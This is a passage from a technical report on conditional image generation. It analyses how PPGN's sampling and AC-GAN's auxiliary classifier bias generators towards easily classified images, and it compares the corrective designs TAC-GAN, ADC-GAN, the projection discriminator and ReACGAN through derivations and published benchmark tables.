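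Turning the noise down remained common in later image samplers. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that when the steps are large enough to be useful, the correct amount of noise overwhelms the gradient. They used a noise level of 0.01, which by the same formula raises the target to the power 20,000, and they acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler. *JEM++* (2021) cites a finding that the noise term matters little and that a low level seems to improve the images.

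Good-looking output from such a chain is weak evidence that the chain follows its stated density. In *No MCMC for me*, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model of handwritten digits with a method that relies on approximate sampling. They chose a type of model that also allows exact sampling. The approximate samples looked like digits, but exact samples from the same trained model did not.

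### A prior trained without noise

The Noiseless version has a second theoretical gap, because Alain and Bengio's result depends on training noise. Without it, the best reconstruction of any input is the input itself, so the correction is zero everywhere and carries no information about p(x). *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls an autoencoder that has learned this identity function useless.

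The loop in Noiseless Joint PPGN-h makes corrections because Nguyen and colleagues never trained it to reconstruct codes. They trained the generator as a GAN that also had to match real photographs in pixels and in pool5 features. Each correction is the difference between a code and the code recovered from the image it generates. No theorem connects that difference to the gradient of log p(h), so the Noiseless version has only a heuristic prior.

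There is some evidence that the heuristic works. The researchers added noise to the codes of real photographs, and the generator still drew good images when the noise's standard deviation was 20% of the average fc6 value. If the loop pulls these disturbed codes back, it should also pull back strange codes that the classifier's gradient produces. The researchers suggest that GAN training may help by mapping many codes to similar, realistic images. That mapping could also narrow the range of images before the classifier has any influence.

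The gap also makes it impossible to say exactly how heavily the Noiseless version weights its classifier. PPGN-h is trained with noise of σ = 1, so it weights the classifier's gradient 100,000 times as heavily as the prior's. The Noiseless version has the same ratio of multipliers, but it has no σ to convert its corrections into a gradient of log p(h).

### Measured quality and diversity

Nguyen and colleagues compared PPGN with real ImageNet photographs and with the auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which produced smaller images.

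| Measure | Real photographs | PPGN, 256 × 256 | PPGN reduced to 128 × 128 | AC-GAN, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception accuracy | 76.1% | 59.6% | 54.8% | 10.1% |
| Inception Score | 210.4 | 60.6 | 47.7 | Not reported |
| Similarity within a class (MS-SSIM) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | Not reported |
| Classes above the diversity threshold | 999 of 1,000 | 829 | 770 | 847 |

Inception accuracy is the share of images that Inception, another ImageNet classifier, assigns to the intended class. The Inception Score is high when the same network classifies each image with high confidence and its predictions vary across the set. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images and reaches 1 when they are identical, so a higher average within a class means less variety. A class passes the diversity threshold if its generated images vary more than the photographs in the least varied class of ImageNet.

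PPGN's images were far easier to classify than AC-GAN's, but they fell short of real photographs on every measure. The paper describes the two generators as similarly diverse because PPGN's images varied more than the most uniform class in ImageNet in 829 classes, and AC-GAN's did in 847. But those counts come from images of different sizes. At the same size, PPGN passed this threshold in 770 classes, 77 fewer than AC-GAN. The threshold is also lenient, because a class with very varied real photographs can lose much of its range and still pass.

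The measurements do not show why diversity was low. The extreme weight on the classifier may have reduced it. The generator's GAN training may have too, since GANs often learn only the most common kinds of example in varied data (Sharma, 2023, *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks*). Short chains with almost no noise could also miss parts of a class. Separating these causes would require measuring diversity while varying the classifier's weight and the noise with the generator held fixed, but the published sweeps were assessed only by eye.

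For the best-known displays of PPGN's diversity, of volcanoes and pool tables, the researchers ran 10 chains of 200 steps per class, discarded every image to which the classifier gave less than 0.97 confidence, and picked 400 of the rest at random. The remaining volcanoes do look varied, with glaciers, forests, sunsets and one or two peaks. But AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs was only 60.3%, so the same filter would remove more than half of those. In the two-class example with normal distributions, it would keep about 23% of the real members of class +, and none below x = 1.74. Filtering by confidence therefore adds a bias towards easy examples, even if the sampler has none. The supplement also shows images chosen without regard to confidence, including one random image for each of 120 random classes, and these are a fairer guide to quality.

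### Where fooling images came back

With a learned prior and an ImageNet classifier, most results were recognisable objects, whereas searches without a prior had mostly produced unrecognisable patterns. The evidence is visual inspection and the Inception accuracy of 59.6%. Inception was not used to steer the chain, so it would probably not have assigned the intended class to an image that exploited a quirk of AlexNet alone. But it was trained on the same photographs and 1,000 classes as AlexNet, and adversarial examples often transfer between such networks. Scores based on Inception also have other flaws, and the experiments did not have human judges count the recognisable images.

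When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, the system could draw a red car or a blue car on request, but it again produced fooling images for some other captions. They suggest several explanations, including that the gradients from 10 to 15 words may conflict and that the captioning network is itself easy to fool. The same generator had worked well for classes, so a learned prior evidently does not prevent fooling images with every network that might guide the generator.

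Image quality had already fallen in DGN-AM when Nguyen and colleagues used GoogLeNet or a 50-layer ResNet, two newer ImageNet classifiers, instead of the AlexNet variant that produced the generator's codes. They suspected that the cause was the difference in architecture or the newer networks' greater depth, which may weaken the gradient. In either case, the images depended on how well the classifier suited the generator as well as on how good the classifier was.

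More varied sampling can also uncover more of a network's mistakes. Steering PPGN with a hidden unit that responds to faces produced human and dog faces, but also houses with windows placed like eyes. The houses are useful for studying the unit, but a user who wanted faces would count them as errors.

### Later forms of the design

Grathwohl and colleagues also used the product of an image prior and a classifier, but their networks supply both factors and so need no separate generator.

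In 2019, Song and Ermon found a way to keep the correct noise. According to Grathwohl and colleagues, Song and Ermon trained on data with several amounts of added noise, then sampled from the noisiest level to the cleanest in ever smaller steps. This eases the trade-off that Alain and Bengio described, because the high noise levels guide samples that are far from the data and the low levels restore detail. Guided diffusion models later used the same product of image prior and classifier, adding a classifier's gradient to a denoiser that works across many noise levels.

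## Why an auxiliary classifier biases a GAN towards easy examples

Plug and Play Generative Networks use the classifier only during sampling, so a user who dislikes the results can lower the classifier's weight and sample again. The auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN) instead uses a classifier during training. The trained generator runs without it, but any bias from the classifier remains in the generator's parameters. This bias arises even when the discriminator and the classifier are perfect, because the training objective lacks a term.

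### Training with a discriminator and a classifier

The generator in a GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

Let p(x) be the distribution of real images and q(x) the distribution of generated ones. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* restates the result that the best possible discriminator outputs p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Against that discriminator, the generator's loss equals 2JS(p,q) minus a constant. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2. This divergence is zero only when p and q are equal, so an ideal discriminator introduces no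 bias of its own.

AC-GAN gives the generator a class label along with the random numbers, and it gives the discriminator network a second output with a probability for each class. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* builds the objective from two quantities, both of which cover real and generated images:

- L_S is the average log-probability that the network gives to the correct source, real or generated.
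- L_C is the average log-probability that it gives to the correct class, which for a generated image is the class requested.

The discriminator network maximises L_S + L_C, and the generator maximises L_C − L_S. Their objectives are opposed on L_S, but both networks are trained to increase L_C. The source output does not use the label, so it compares real and generated images pooled across all classes. A generator that drew wolves for "husky" and huskies for "wolf" would pass that comparison, and only the class output could detect the swap. Later versions multiply L_C by a weight λ, which is 1 in the original.

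### The entropy that the objective leaves out

The generator's classification loss is the average of −ln C(y|x) over its images, where C(y|x) is the classifier's confidence in the requested class. Let q(y|x) be the share of requests for class y among all the occasions on which the generator produces image x. Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, so the loss splits in two:

classification loss = H_q(Y|X) + average of KL(q(y|x) ‖ C(y|x))

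H_q(Y|X) is the conditional entropy of the class given the generated image. It is zero if the generator never produces the same image for two classes. The KL term is zero if the classifier's class probabilities for each image match the generator's. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the loss is never smaller than the entropy, so if the loss is close to zero, the entropy must be too.

*Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as a term missing from AC-GAN's objective. As with the grey shapes, the generator can lower the entropy H_q(Y|X) by changing which images it makes, so a correct objective for it would have to subtract that entropy.

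*Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* gives another form of the loss for the case in which the classifier is perfect, so that C(y|x) = p(y|x). Write Q_XY for the joint distribution of generated images and their labels, Q_X for the images alone, and P_XY and P_X for the real counterparts. For any image and label,

−ln p(y|x) = ln[q(x,y)/p(x,y)] − ln[q(x)/p(x)] − ln q(y|x)

and averaging over the generator's output gives

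classification loss = KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) − KL(Q_X‖P_X) + H_q(Y|X)

For the collection of huskies and wolves, in bits, the terms are:

| Generator | KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) | KL(Q_X‖P_X) | H_q(Y\|X) | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the collection | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clear animals only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

For the second generator, the minus sign cancels the 0.74-bit penalty exactly, so only the discriminator can penalise it for the missing grey shapes.

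The paper treats the minus sign as a separate defect that makes training less stable, which may be true in practice. In theory, though, the difference between the two KL terms equals the average of KL(q(y|x)‖p(y|x)), which is never negative and is zero for a faithful generator. Without the entropy term and with an ideal discriminator, the faithful generator would therefore have the lowest possible loss.

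It may seem odd that a sampler can give the classifier a weight of one and be exactly right, as with the product p(x) p(y|x), while AC-GAN is biased at the same weight. The explanation is again the entropy. If the generator receives requests in the real class proportions, its average divergence from the target conditional distributions is

average of KL(Q_X|Y ‖ P_X|Y) = KL(Q_X‖P_X) + classification loss − H_q(Y|X)

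A correct sampler makes this sum zero. Its noise provides the entropy term by spreading out the images of each class separately. AC-GAN's discriminator receives only images pooled across classes, so it can't provide that term.

### When the pooled images are right but the classes are wrong

Gong and colleagues proved that AC-GAN can misrepresent individual classes even if its images, pooled across classes, match the real distribution (Q_X = P_X). In that case, the generator can only change which class each image appears under. For a given image, the classification loss is a weighted average of −ln C(y|x) over the classes, and the generator sets the weights. The average is lowest when all the weight is on the class in which the classifier has the most confidence. An image that is a husky 60% of the time and a wolf 40% of the time should appear under both labels in those proportions, but the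 generator minimizes the loss by always putting it under "husky".

In the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions, with means of +1 and −1, the generator that minimises the classification loss assigns every number above zero to class + and every number below zero to class −. About 16% of the real class + lies below zero, and the generator replaces these members with numbers above zero that really belong to class −. The standard deviation of class + falls from 1 to 0.80, and the perfect classifier's average confidence in it rises from 0.78 to 0.84.

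Just above zero, however, the generated class is twice as dense as the real one. In this case the generator separates the classes at the decision boundary instead of avoiding it. The combined samples still include all the hard examples, but each now has only one label.

The proof treats each image separately and ignores that the requests fix the size of each class. This makes no difference in the normal example, which is symmetric, but it does for the huskies. Half of all requests are for "husky". If the pooled output is correct, clear huskies make up 30% of it, so grey shapes must fill the remaining 20% under that label. The other half of the grey shapes must then appear under "wolf", which is the correct division. The theorem therefore can't explain a loss of grey shapes, because they disappear only if the generator changes the pooled output.

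Gong and colleagues tested their result on three overlapping normal distributions with means of 0, 3 and 6 and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. AC-GAN learned three classes that the classifier's boundaries separated perfectly. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* reports a similar test with the discriminator's loss removed. The generator then produced nearly the same number for each sample in a class, so the classification loss evidently did nothing to preserve variety.

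### Training the classifier on generated images as well

Many later implementations train AC-GAN's classifier only on real images. The ideal classifier is then p(y|x) regardless of what the generator produces, as it is for a frozen classifier.

The original AC-GAN trains the classifier on generated images too, with the requested class as the correct answer. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the ideal classifier becomes

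C(y|x) = (p(x,y) + q(x,y)) / (p(x) + q(x))

which now depends on the generator. To see whether this removes the bias, suppose the generator has already learned the real distribution, so that q = p. The formula then reduces to p(y|x), and the generator gets exactly the same push towards lower entropy as before. The faithful distribution is therefore not a resting point in the original version either. The argument covers only that one point, so it doesn't show where training will end up.

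Away from that point, the generated images can make matters worse. Take the image that is a husky 60% of the time, and suppose the generator produces it at the correct overall rate but always for "husky". Training on this mistake along with the real images raises the ideal classifier's confidence in "husky" from 0.6 to 0.8, which lowers the generator's loss on the image from 0.51 to 0.22. The generator could even lower its loss by using round grey shapes for huskies and narrow ones for wolves, although shape carries no information about the class in the real collection. This wouldn't work with a classifier trained only on real images, because it would give each class a probability of 0.5 whatever the shape.

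Dinh, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning*, constructed a case in which training gets stuck in such an agreement. The real points of two classes lie on separate vertical line segments, so no point belongs to both classes and the real conditional entropy is zero. The classifier is a straight line through the origin. The generator has one adjustable number, which determines whether it places each class on the correct side or the wrong one. Gradient descent can then settle in a state where the generator has swapped the sides and the classifier has adapted to the swap. In their numerical example, with a weight of 2, the classifier labels every generated point as requested but mislabels 65% of the real points.

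The generator in this proof is artificial, chosen to have such a trap, so the result doesn't show that the problem is common. But it does show that AC-GAN can fail even when the classes don't overlap, because the classifier has learned from the generator's output.

### The missing zeros

Gong and colleagues credit Shu, Bui and Ermon (2017) with first showing that AC-GAN under-produces images near the decision boundary. Gong and colleagues' clearest test used handwritten digits from MNIST, regrouped into two new classes. Class A contained zeros and ones, and class B contained zeros and twos. Zeros made up half of the data, and each was equally likely to belong to either class, so a perfect classifier would give each class a probability of 0.5 for a zero.

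The share of zeros in AC-GAN's output fell as soon as the classification loss had any weight. Once the weight exceeded 2, the generator produced almost no zeros. A standard GAN without the classification loss produced all three digits.

Another variant trained the classifier only on generated images, so the two labels could take on whatever meanings the generator and classifier converged on. The generator used one label for zeros and the other for ones and twos. This also removed the ambiguity, but by changing the classes instead of the images.

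Gong and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 5,000 images of each digit in each group and raised the weight from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5. They counted the generated digits with a separate classifier trained on zeros, ones and twos. The share of zeros among AC-GAN's digits again fell as the weight rose, while the proportions generated by their corrected method, TAC-GAN, stayed close to the true ones.

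Shu's group also trained AC-GAN on the ordinary ten digit classes, and it never produced a 1 with serifs. A 1 with a flag or a foot looks more like a 7 or a 2 than a plain stroke does, so it lies closer to the decision boundary. It is plausible that the classifier discouraged serifs for this reason, but the evidence is weaker than for the zeros. Serifed ones are uncommon in MNIST, and a GAN can lose uncommon images even without a classifier. Varying the weight on the classification loss and counting the serifed ones would help distinguish these explanations.

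### Working out the share of zeros by hand

The digit experiment can be solved exactly if the classifier is perfect and frozen and the discriminator is ideal. The following calculation is original to this report.

Let q now be the share of zeros in the generator's output. By symmetry, the ones and twos each have a share of (1 − q)/2. They cost nothing in classification loss, because the classifier recognises them with certainty. Each zero costs −ln 0.5 = ln 2, whichever class it appears under. With a weight of w, the generator therefore minimises

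2JS + w q ln 2

where JS compares the generated shares with the real ones. Zeros have a share of q in the output and 0.5 in the data, so the derivative of 2JS with respect to q is

ln[ q(1.5 − q) / ((0.5 + q)(1 − q)) ]

Setting the sum of this and w ln 2 to zero gives the condition for the optimum:

q(1.5 − q) / ((0.5 + q)(1 − q)) = 2^(−w)

| Weight w | Share of zeros | Average confidence in the requested class |
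|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 83% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 2 | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 4% | 98% |

At the original AC-GAN weight of 1, more than half of the zeros are missing. Confidence rises with each row of the table as the output gets further from the data.

Any positive weight w, however small, produces the bias. Near q = 0.5, lowering the share of zeros by a small amount δ increases 2JS by about δ² but reduces the classification loss by about 0.69wδ. The reduction is larger than the increase when δ is small enough. For small weights, the best δ is about 0.35w, so a weight of 0.1 lowers the share of zeros by about 3.5 percentage points.

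At a weight of 2, this calculation predicts 10% zeros, but the experiment "almost never" produced them. Real discriminators are not ideal, and GANs also drop kinds of image for other reasons. The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the other loss. If the generator minimised JS instead of 2JS, a weight of 2 would act like a weight of 4 and leave about 2% zeros. Many GANs use different losses, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

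### A loss that resists small weights

Dinh and colleagues proved a related result for the two normal distributions with means of +1 and −1. They gave the generator the correct means, so it had to learn only the standard deviation v, whose true value is 1. In place of the Jensen–Shannon divergence they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the generated numbers to match the real ones. The generator then minimises

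|1 − v| + λ Q(1/v)

plus a constant. Q(1/v) is the share of generated numbers that fall on the wrong side of zero. It gets smaller as v shrinks, and they proved that the best v approaches zero as λ grows without limit. At a high enough weight, the generator would produce little except the mean of each class.

But their formula also implies that weights below about 3.6 do no harm in this case, because the correct value v = 1 remains the best choice. At about 3.6, the best value drops abruptly to 0.6, and it keeps shrinking as the weight grows. The distance |1 − v| has a sharp corner at v = 1, so even a tiny reduction in v increases it proportionally, and a small classifier weight can't outweigh that increase. The digit calculation came out differently because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is flat at its minimum, so small changes barely increase it.

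The proof makes some generous assumptions. It measures the Wasserstein distance for each class separately, whereas AC-GAN's discriminator compares pooled images. It also counts mistakes instead of using log-probabilities, so a number just on the right side of zero adds nothing to the loss. The proof therefore does not establish that 3.6 is a safe weight for a real GAN. The example shows only that the choice of GAN loss affects whether a small classifier weight causes bias.

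### How much of AC-GAN's lost variety this explains

*Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, which introduced AC-GAN, split the 1,000 ImageNet classes among 100 separate models, each trained on ten. When one model was trained on more than ten classes, with nine random restarts for each class count, the images within a class quickly became more alike than those in the least varied class of real photographs. The paper offers no well-supported explanation for this loss of variety.

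The missing entropy term may explain some of AC-GAN's lack of variety, but probably not all of it. Gong and colleagues object that Shu, Bui and Ermon's account relies on a large weight, while AC-GAN's images lack variety at small weights too. The digit calculation partly answers this objection, since it shows a bias at every positive weight. But at a weight of 0.2, the bias only reduces the share of zeros from 50% to 43%, which is far from making all the images of a class look the same. Gong and colleagues' own theorem has a similar limit, because in the example with two normal distributions, cutting the classes apart at the boundary still leaves each with 80% of its original spread.

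Among the ImageNet classes whose generated images varied no more than those of the least varied real class, 74% had an Inception accuracy of 1% or less. This doesn't fit a bias towards easy examples, which Inception should have recognised easily. AC-GAN's generator was trained with a different classifier, so some of these images may have exploited errors in that classifier. But it seems more likely that training had broken down for many of those classes.

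### When the bias is harmless or useful

If real classes hardly overlap, a perfect classifier assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct class for almost every real image. A faithful generator then already has a classification loss close to zero and can gain little by leaving images out. Suppose only 1% of the images in the digit example were ambiguous, instead of half. By the same calculation with a weight of 1, ambiguous images would make up about 0.33% of the output. The overall distribution would change by less than one percentage point, but about two thirds of the ambiguous images would still disappear. How much this matters depends on how much the user needs those rare cases.

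It is hard to tell how much the classes in a real dataset overlap. Gong and colleagues cite the best accuracy at the time on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, as a sign of some overlap. That accuracy was 91.3%, but a better classifier might avoid some of the remaining errors, so 8.7% is closer to an upper limit on the error rate that overlap makes unavoidable.

An imperfect classifier can also create bias where the classes don't overlap, because the generator's loss depends on that classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives a serifed 1 only a 0.8 probability of being a 1, avoiding serifs lowers the generator's loss, even if no person would mistake the digit for a 7. A better classifier would fix this part of the problem but wouldn't restore the zeros.

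For some purposes the bias is welcome. A guide to dog breeds needs a picture of a husky that readers can recognise, rather than a grey shape in the snow, even though such photographs exist. The discriminator partly limits the bias by penalising images that look unlike any real ones. But the same output would be bad training data. A digit classifier that used images from an AC-GAN with a weight of 2 would be trained on only a fifth as many zeros as it should be.

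A user with both needs would be better off with an unbiased generator and a separate filter that discards images below a chosen confidence. The filter introduces much the same bias, but the user can turn the filter off, whereas removing the bias from an AC-GAN requires retraining it.

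## Changed training objectives that remove the bias, and a rival explanation of the collapse

AC-GAN's generator can lower its classification loss by avoiding ambiguous images, because its objective does not subtract the entropy H_q(Y|X). Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published three designs without this incentive. TAC-GAN adds a second classifier that estimates the missing entropy. ADC-GAN uses one classifier to label each image both by class and as real or generated. The projection discriminator scores an image and its label together, without a classifier. All three beat AC-GAN in published tests, sometimes by very large margins. Part of the margin probably comes from AC-GAN runs in which training had broken down. A 2021 paper attributes such breakdowns to unstable gradients.

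### A second classifier that the generator works against

TAC-GAN, by Gong and colleagues, keeps AC-GAN's discriminator and classifier and adds a second classifier, C′, which learns only from generated images, with the requested class as the correct answer. The generator's objective rewards it when the first classifier is right and the second is wrong, so its classification loss becomes

average of [−ln C(y|x) + ln C′(y|x)]

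The best possible C′ gives each class the probability q(y|x), so the average of ln C′(y|x) is −H_q(Y|X), the term that AC-GAN omits. If the first classifier is perfect, the two parts add up to the average of KL(q(y|x)‖p(y|x)), which is zero when every image appears under each class in the right proportion.

One image is a husky 60% of the time and a wolf 40% of the time. If the generator produces it only for "husky", the first classifier adds a loss of 0.51, and C′ subtracts nothing because it can predict the label with certainty. If the generator produces it for both classes in the correct proportions, the first classifier adds 0.67 on average and C′ subtracts the same amount. The correct proportions now give the lower loss, whereas under AC-GAN they gave the higher one.

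Gong and colleagues proved that a generator trained only to defeat C′ would do best by making all the classes identical, so the first classifier is needed to keep the classes distinct.

The entropy estimate is only as accurate as C′, which has to keep up with a changing generator. If C′ lags behind, the generator can lower its loss by producing images that C′ has not yet learned to classify, even if they are no more faithful to the class.

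The corrected loss, which equals KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) − KL(Q_X‖P_X), also means that only the discriminator constrains which images the generator makes. A generator that makes only clear huskies and clear wolves has a classification loss of zero, the same as one that matches the real data.

### A classifier that labels images as real or generated

ADC-GAN, the design proposed in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, removes this gap. Its classifier has two labels for every class, such as "real husky" and "generated husky". With equal numbers of real and generated images, the ideal classifier gives the first label a probability of p(x,y)/(p(x) + q(x)) and the second q(x,y)/(p(x) + q(x)). The generator minimises the average logarithm of the second divided by the first. The denominators cancel, which leaves

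average of ln[q(x,y)/p(x,y)] = KL(Q_XY‖P_XY)

This is zero only if the generator produces every image for every class as often as it occurs in reality. The collection of huskies and wolves shows the difference between the methods, again in bits:

| Method | What its class-related loss measures | Faithful generator | Clear animals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) − KL(Q_X‖P_X) + H_q(Y\|X) | 0.4 | 0 |
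| TAC-GAN | KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) − KL(Q_X‖P_X) | 0 | 0 |
| ADC-GAN | KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) | 0 | 0.74 |
| Projection discriminator | JS(P_XY, Q_XY) | 0 | 0.24 |

The first three methods also have a discriminator that compares the pooled images. In ADC-GAN, the faithful generator is optimal for both the discriminator and the classifier, so in theory changing their relative weight doesn't move the optimum. However, the KL divergence is taken in the direction that penalises omissions only mildly, so a generator that has lost some images may recover them slowly.

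A classifier that never sees generated images can't show how they differ from real ones. But adding generated images to its training data, as the original AC-GAN did, isn't enough if real and generated huskies get the same label. AM-GAN gives all generated images one extra label, "generated", but *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* derives a bound on AM-GAN's loss that still contains the conditional entropy H_q(Y|X). To remove the bias, the network has to estimate how often the generator produces an image for a particular class, and the objective has to use that estimate.

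### Judging the image and its label together

Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, had already suspected that AC-GAN and PPGN favour images that are easy to classify. Their discriminator receives an image with its label and judges whether the pair is real. The ideal score for a pair is

ln[p(x,y)/q(x,y)] = ln[p(x)/q(x)] + ln[p(y|x)/q(y|x)]

A grey shape labelled "husky" scores zero if the generator makes such pairs as often as they occur, so its ambiguity costs nothing.

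Earlier conditional discriminators simply appended the label to the image or to its features. Miyato and Koyama instead derived a form for the score by assuming that softmax classifiers using the same image features, φ(x), could represent both p(y|x) and q(y|x). The logarithm of their ratio is then an inner product between φ(x) and a learned vector v_y for the class, plus a normalising term that depends on the image but not on the label. They merged that term with the first ratio into one function ψ, which gives

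score(x,y) = v_y · φ(x) + ψ(φ(x))

*Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* objects that ψ contains no label information and so can't stand in for the normalising term. This objection seems too strong. The normalising term sums over all the classes, so it has a single value for each image, which a flexible enough network could learn. The paper has better evidence that the design learns less about classes. A simple classifier trained on the discriminator's features for CIFAR-100 correctly labelled 37.9% of validation images, compared with 55.3% using AC-GAN's features and 64.2% using ADC-GAN's.

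The paper also points out that the ideal score is undefined for pairs that neither the data nor the generator produces. This probably matters little, since the discriminator can learn to reject such pairs once the generator starts producing them.

The choice of GAN loss is a more practical problem. The derivation assumes the standard logarithmic loss, but Miyato and Koyama used the hinge loss in their experiments, as many later GANs did. Gong and colleagues note that the projection design loses its theoretical guarantee with the hinge loss. Miyato and Koyama also wrote that it was unclear how the assumed form affects the generator's training. Projection discriminators still became widely used, and the 2024 survey *GANs Conditioning Methods* reports that the StyleGAN family adopted them.

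### Tests with known distributions

Gong and colleagues could test the missing entropy term directly on three overlapping normal distributions because the true density of each class is known. AC-GAN had separated the classes at the classifier's boundaries. With the logarithmic loss, TAC-GAN and the projection discriminator both learned the overlapping shapes. The researchers then varied the distance between neighbouring means from 1 to 5. TAC-GAN's error stayed near zero throughout, the projection discriminator's was slightly larger, and AC-GAN's was large. With the hinge loss, only TAC-GAN still learned the distributions.

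*Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* repeats the test without the discriminator's loss. TAC-GAN then failed, as expected if it relies on the discriminator, rather than its classifiers, to determine which images it generates. ADC-GAN still reproduced all three classes.

These are good tests of the theory, but they provide little evidence about photographs. The networks had three small layers and produced single numbers, and the researchers chose distributions that overlap heavily.

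### Large gaps against a weak baseline

Gong and colleagues compared the methods on photographs using Inception Score, where higher is better, and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. FID compares the statistics of real and generated images inside the Inception network. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each. In the face datasets, each class is one person.

| Dataset | AC-GAN: FID / Inception Score | TAC-GAN | Projection |
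|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.45 / 5.37 | 7.22 / 9.34 | 8.92 / 9.56 |
| ImageNet | 184.41 / 7.26 | 23.75 / 28.86 | 22.77 / 38.05 |
| 200 faces | 95.70 / 27.81 | 29.12 / 48.94 | 66.23 / 32.50 |
| 500 faces | 31.90 / 25.96 | 12.42 / 77.76 | 43.10 / 35.96 |

TAC-GAN did best on the faces, where the classes look most alike, and it still beat projection when the dataset included 2,000 people. This fits the theory, although the comparison with projection also depends on how well each method suits this kind of data.

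AC-GAN's results are harder to interpret. The classifier had a weight of 1 in both AC-GAN and TAC-GAN in these runs, but Gong and colleagues also report that AC-GAN needs a very small weight to score well. They used 0.2 for the sample images in their supplement. The equal-weight comparison therefore doesn't show how much better TAC-GAN is than a well-tuned AC-GAN, although it does show that TAC-GAN is less sensitive to the weight.

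The Inception Scores are a stronger reason for doubt. The Inception Score is high when classifications are confident and varied, so a generator that made only easy examples of all 1,000 ImageNet classes should score well. AC-GAN scored 7.26, about a fifth of projection's score. The predicted bias can't easily explain such a low score, so training had probably collapsed.

Another experiment in the supplement points the same way. Gong and colleagues added PacGAN, which shows the discriminator several images at once so that repetition is easier to detect. AC-GAN's FID on CIFAR-100 fell from 82.45 to 20.94, although its classification loss was unchanged. TAC-GAN with PacGAN still did better, at 6.79. A discriminator that better detects missing variety would also counteract the bias towards easy examples, so the experiment doesn't separate that bias from a general collapse.

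*Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* makes a fairer comparison. It sets the weight of AC-GAN's classifier to 0.2, the best value the researchers found. It uses the best checkpoint of every method, because AC-GAN's training diverged on all the datasets and TAC-GAN's diverged on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images). It also computes FID within each class and averages the results.

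| Method | CIFAR-100: pooled FID | CIFAR-100: FID within classes | Tiny-ImageNet: pooled FID | Tiny-ImageNet: FID within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | 11.24 | 83.06 | 25.02 | 99.04 |
| TAC-GAN | 10.38 | 79.59 | 21.12 | 95.48 |
| Projection | 8.70 | 51.15 | 26.10 | 66.23 |
| ADC-GAN | 8.12 | 49.24 | 19.02 | 63.05 |

On CIFAR-100, the gap between AC-GAN and TAC-GAN on pooled images has shrunk from 75 points to less than one. Within classes, AC-GAN remains far behind projection and ADC-GAN. On Tiny-ImageNet, AC-GAN beats projection on pooled images but does much worse within each class, as one would expect from a generator that gets the overall mix roughly right and the individual classes wrong.

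TAC-GAN's results don't fit this explanation well. It was designed to correct the individual classes, but its scores within classes are only about 4% better than AC-GAN's. Its unstable training may be the reason. If so, restoring the missing term helps little unless the second classifier also trains well.

Miyato and Koyama's ImageNet experiment shows a similar pattern with a different AC-GAN. They used one generator for all 1,000 classes, and by the end of training AC-GAN could produce only one image for most of them. They therefore reported results from its best point, after 80,000 steps. Its Inception Score was then 28.5, nearly as high as the 29.7 that projection reached after 450,000 steps, but its FID within classes was 260.0, compared with 103.1 for projection. The difference in training length may explain some of this, but the AC-GAN images were about as easy to recognise as projection's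 and much further from the real classes.

### Exploding gradients as the cause of collapse

Kang, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Rebooting ACGAN*, looked for the cause of the collapse in the classifier's gradients. AC-GAN's classifier computes each logit as the inner product of the image's feature vector F(x) and a weight vector for the class. The gradient of the classification loss for the weight vector of class k is

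−average of F(x) × (1 if x belongs to class k, otherwise 0, minus C(k|x))

For each image, the size of the gradient is the length of the feature vector times the classifier's error. Nothing limits that length, and early in training the errors are large. If the feature vectors grow longer while the classifier is still often wrong, the gradients explode. The classifier shares most of its layers with the discriminator, and according to Kang and colleagues, those layers then learn to classify images instead of learning to tell real ones from generated ones.

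They argue that this happens more with many classes because early predictions are worse. But the starting errors differ only slightly. A classifier that guesses evenly gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with 1,000, so its error is 0.9 with ten classes and 0.999 with 1,000. The number of classes probably matters mainly because the errors last longer with more classes.

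Their measurements on Tiny-ImageNet and on CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species, fit the account. The features grew, the gradients rose sharply early in training, and FID stopped improving while the classifier's confidence continued to rise. The missing entropy term would also let confidence rise without better images, so the stronger evidence comes from changing the training:

| Change to AC-GAN | FID on CIFAR-100 | FID on Tiny-ImageNet |
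|---|---|---|
| None, with a weight of 1 | 16.92 | 98.75 |
| Weight of 0.25 | 12.30 | 62.86 |
| Clipped gradients | 40.23 | 108.30 |
| Clipped features | 17.47 | 57.65 |
| Normalised features and class vectors | 13.17 | 28.04 |
| ReACGAN's full loss | 12.25 | 27.10 |

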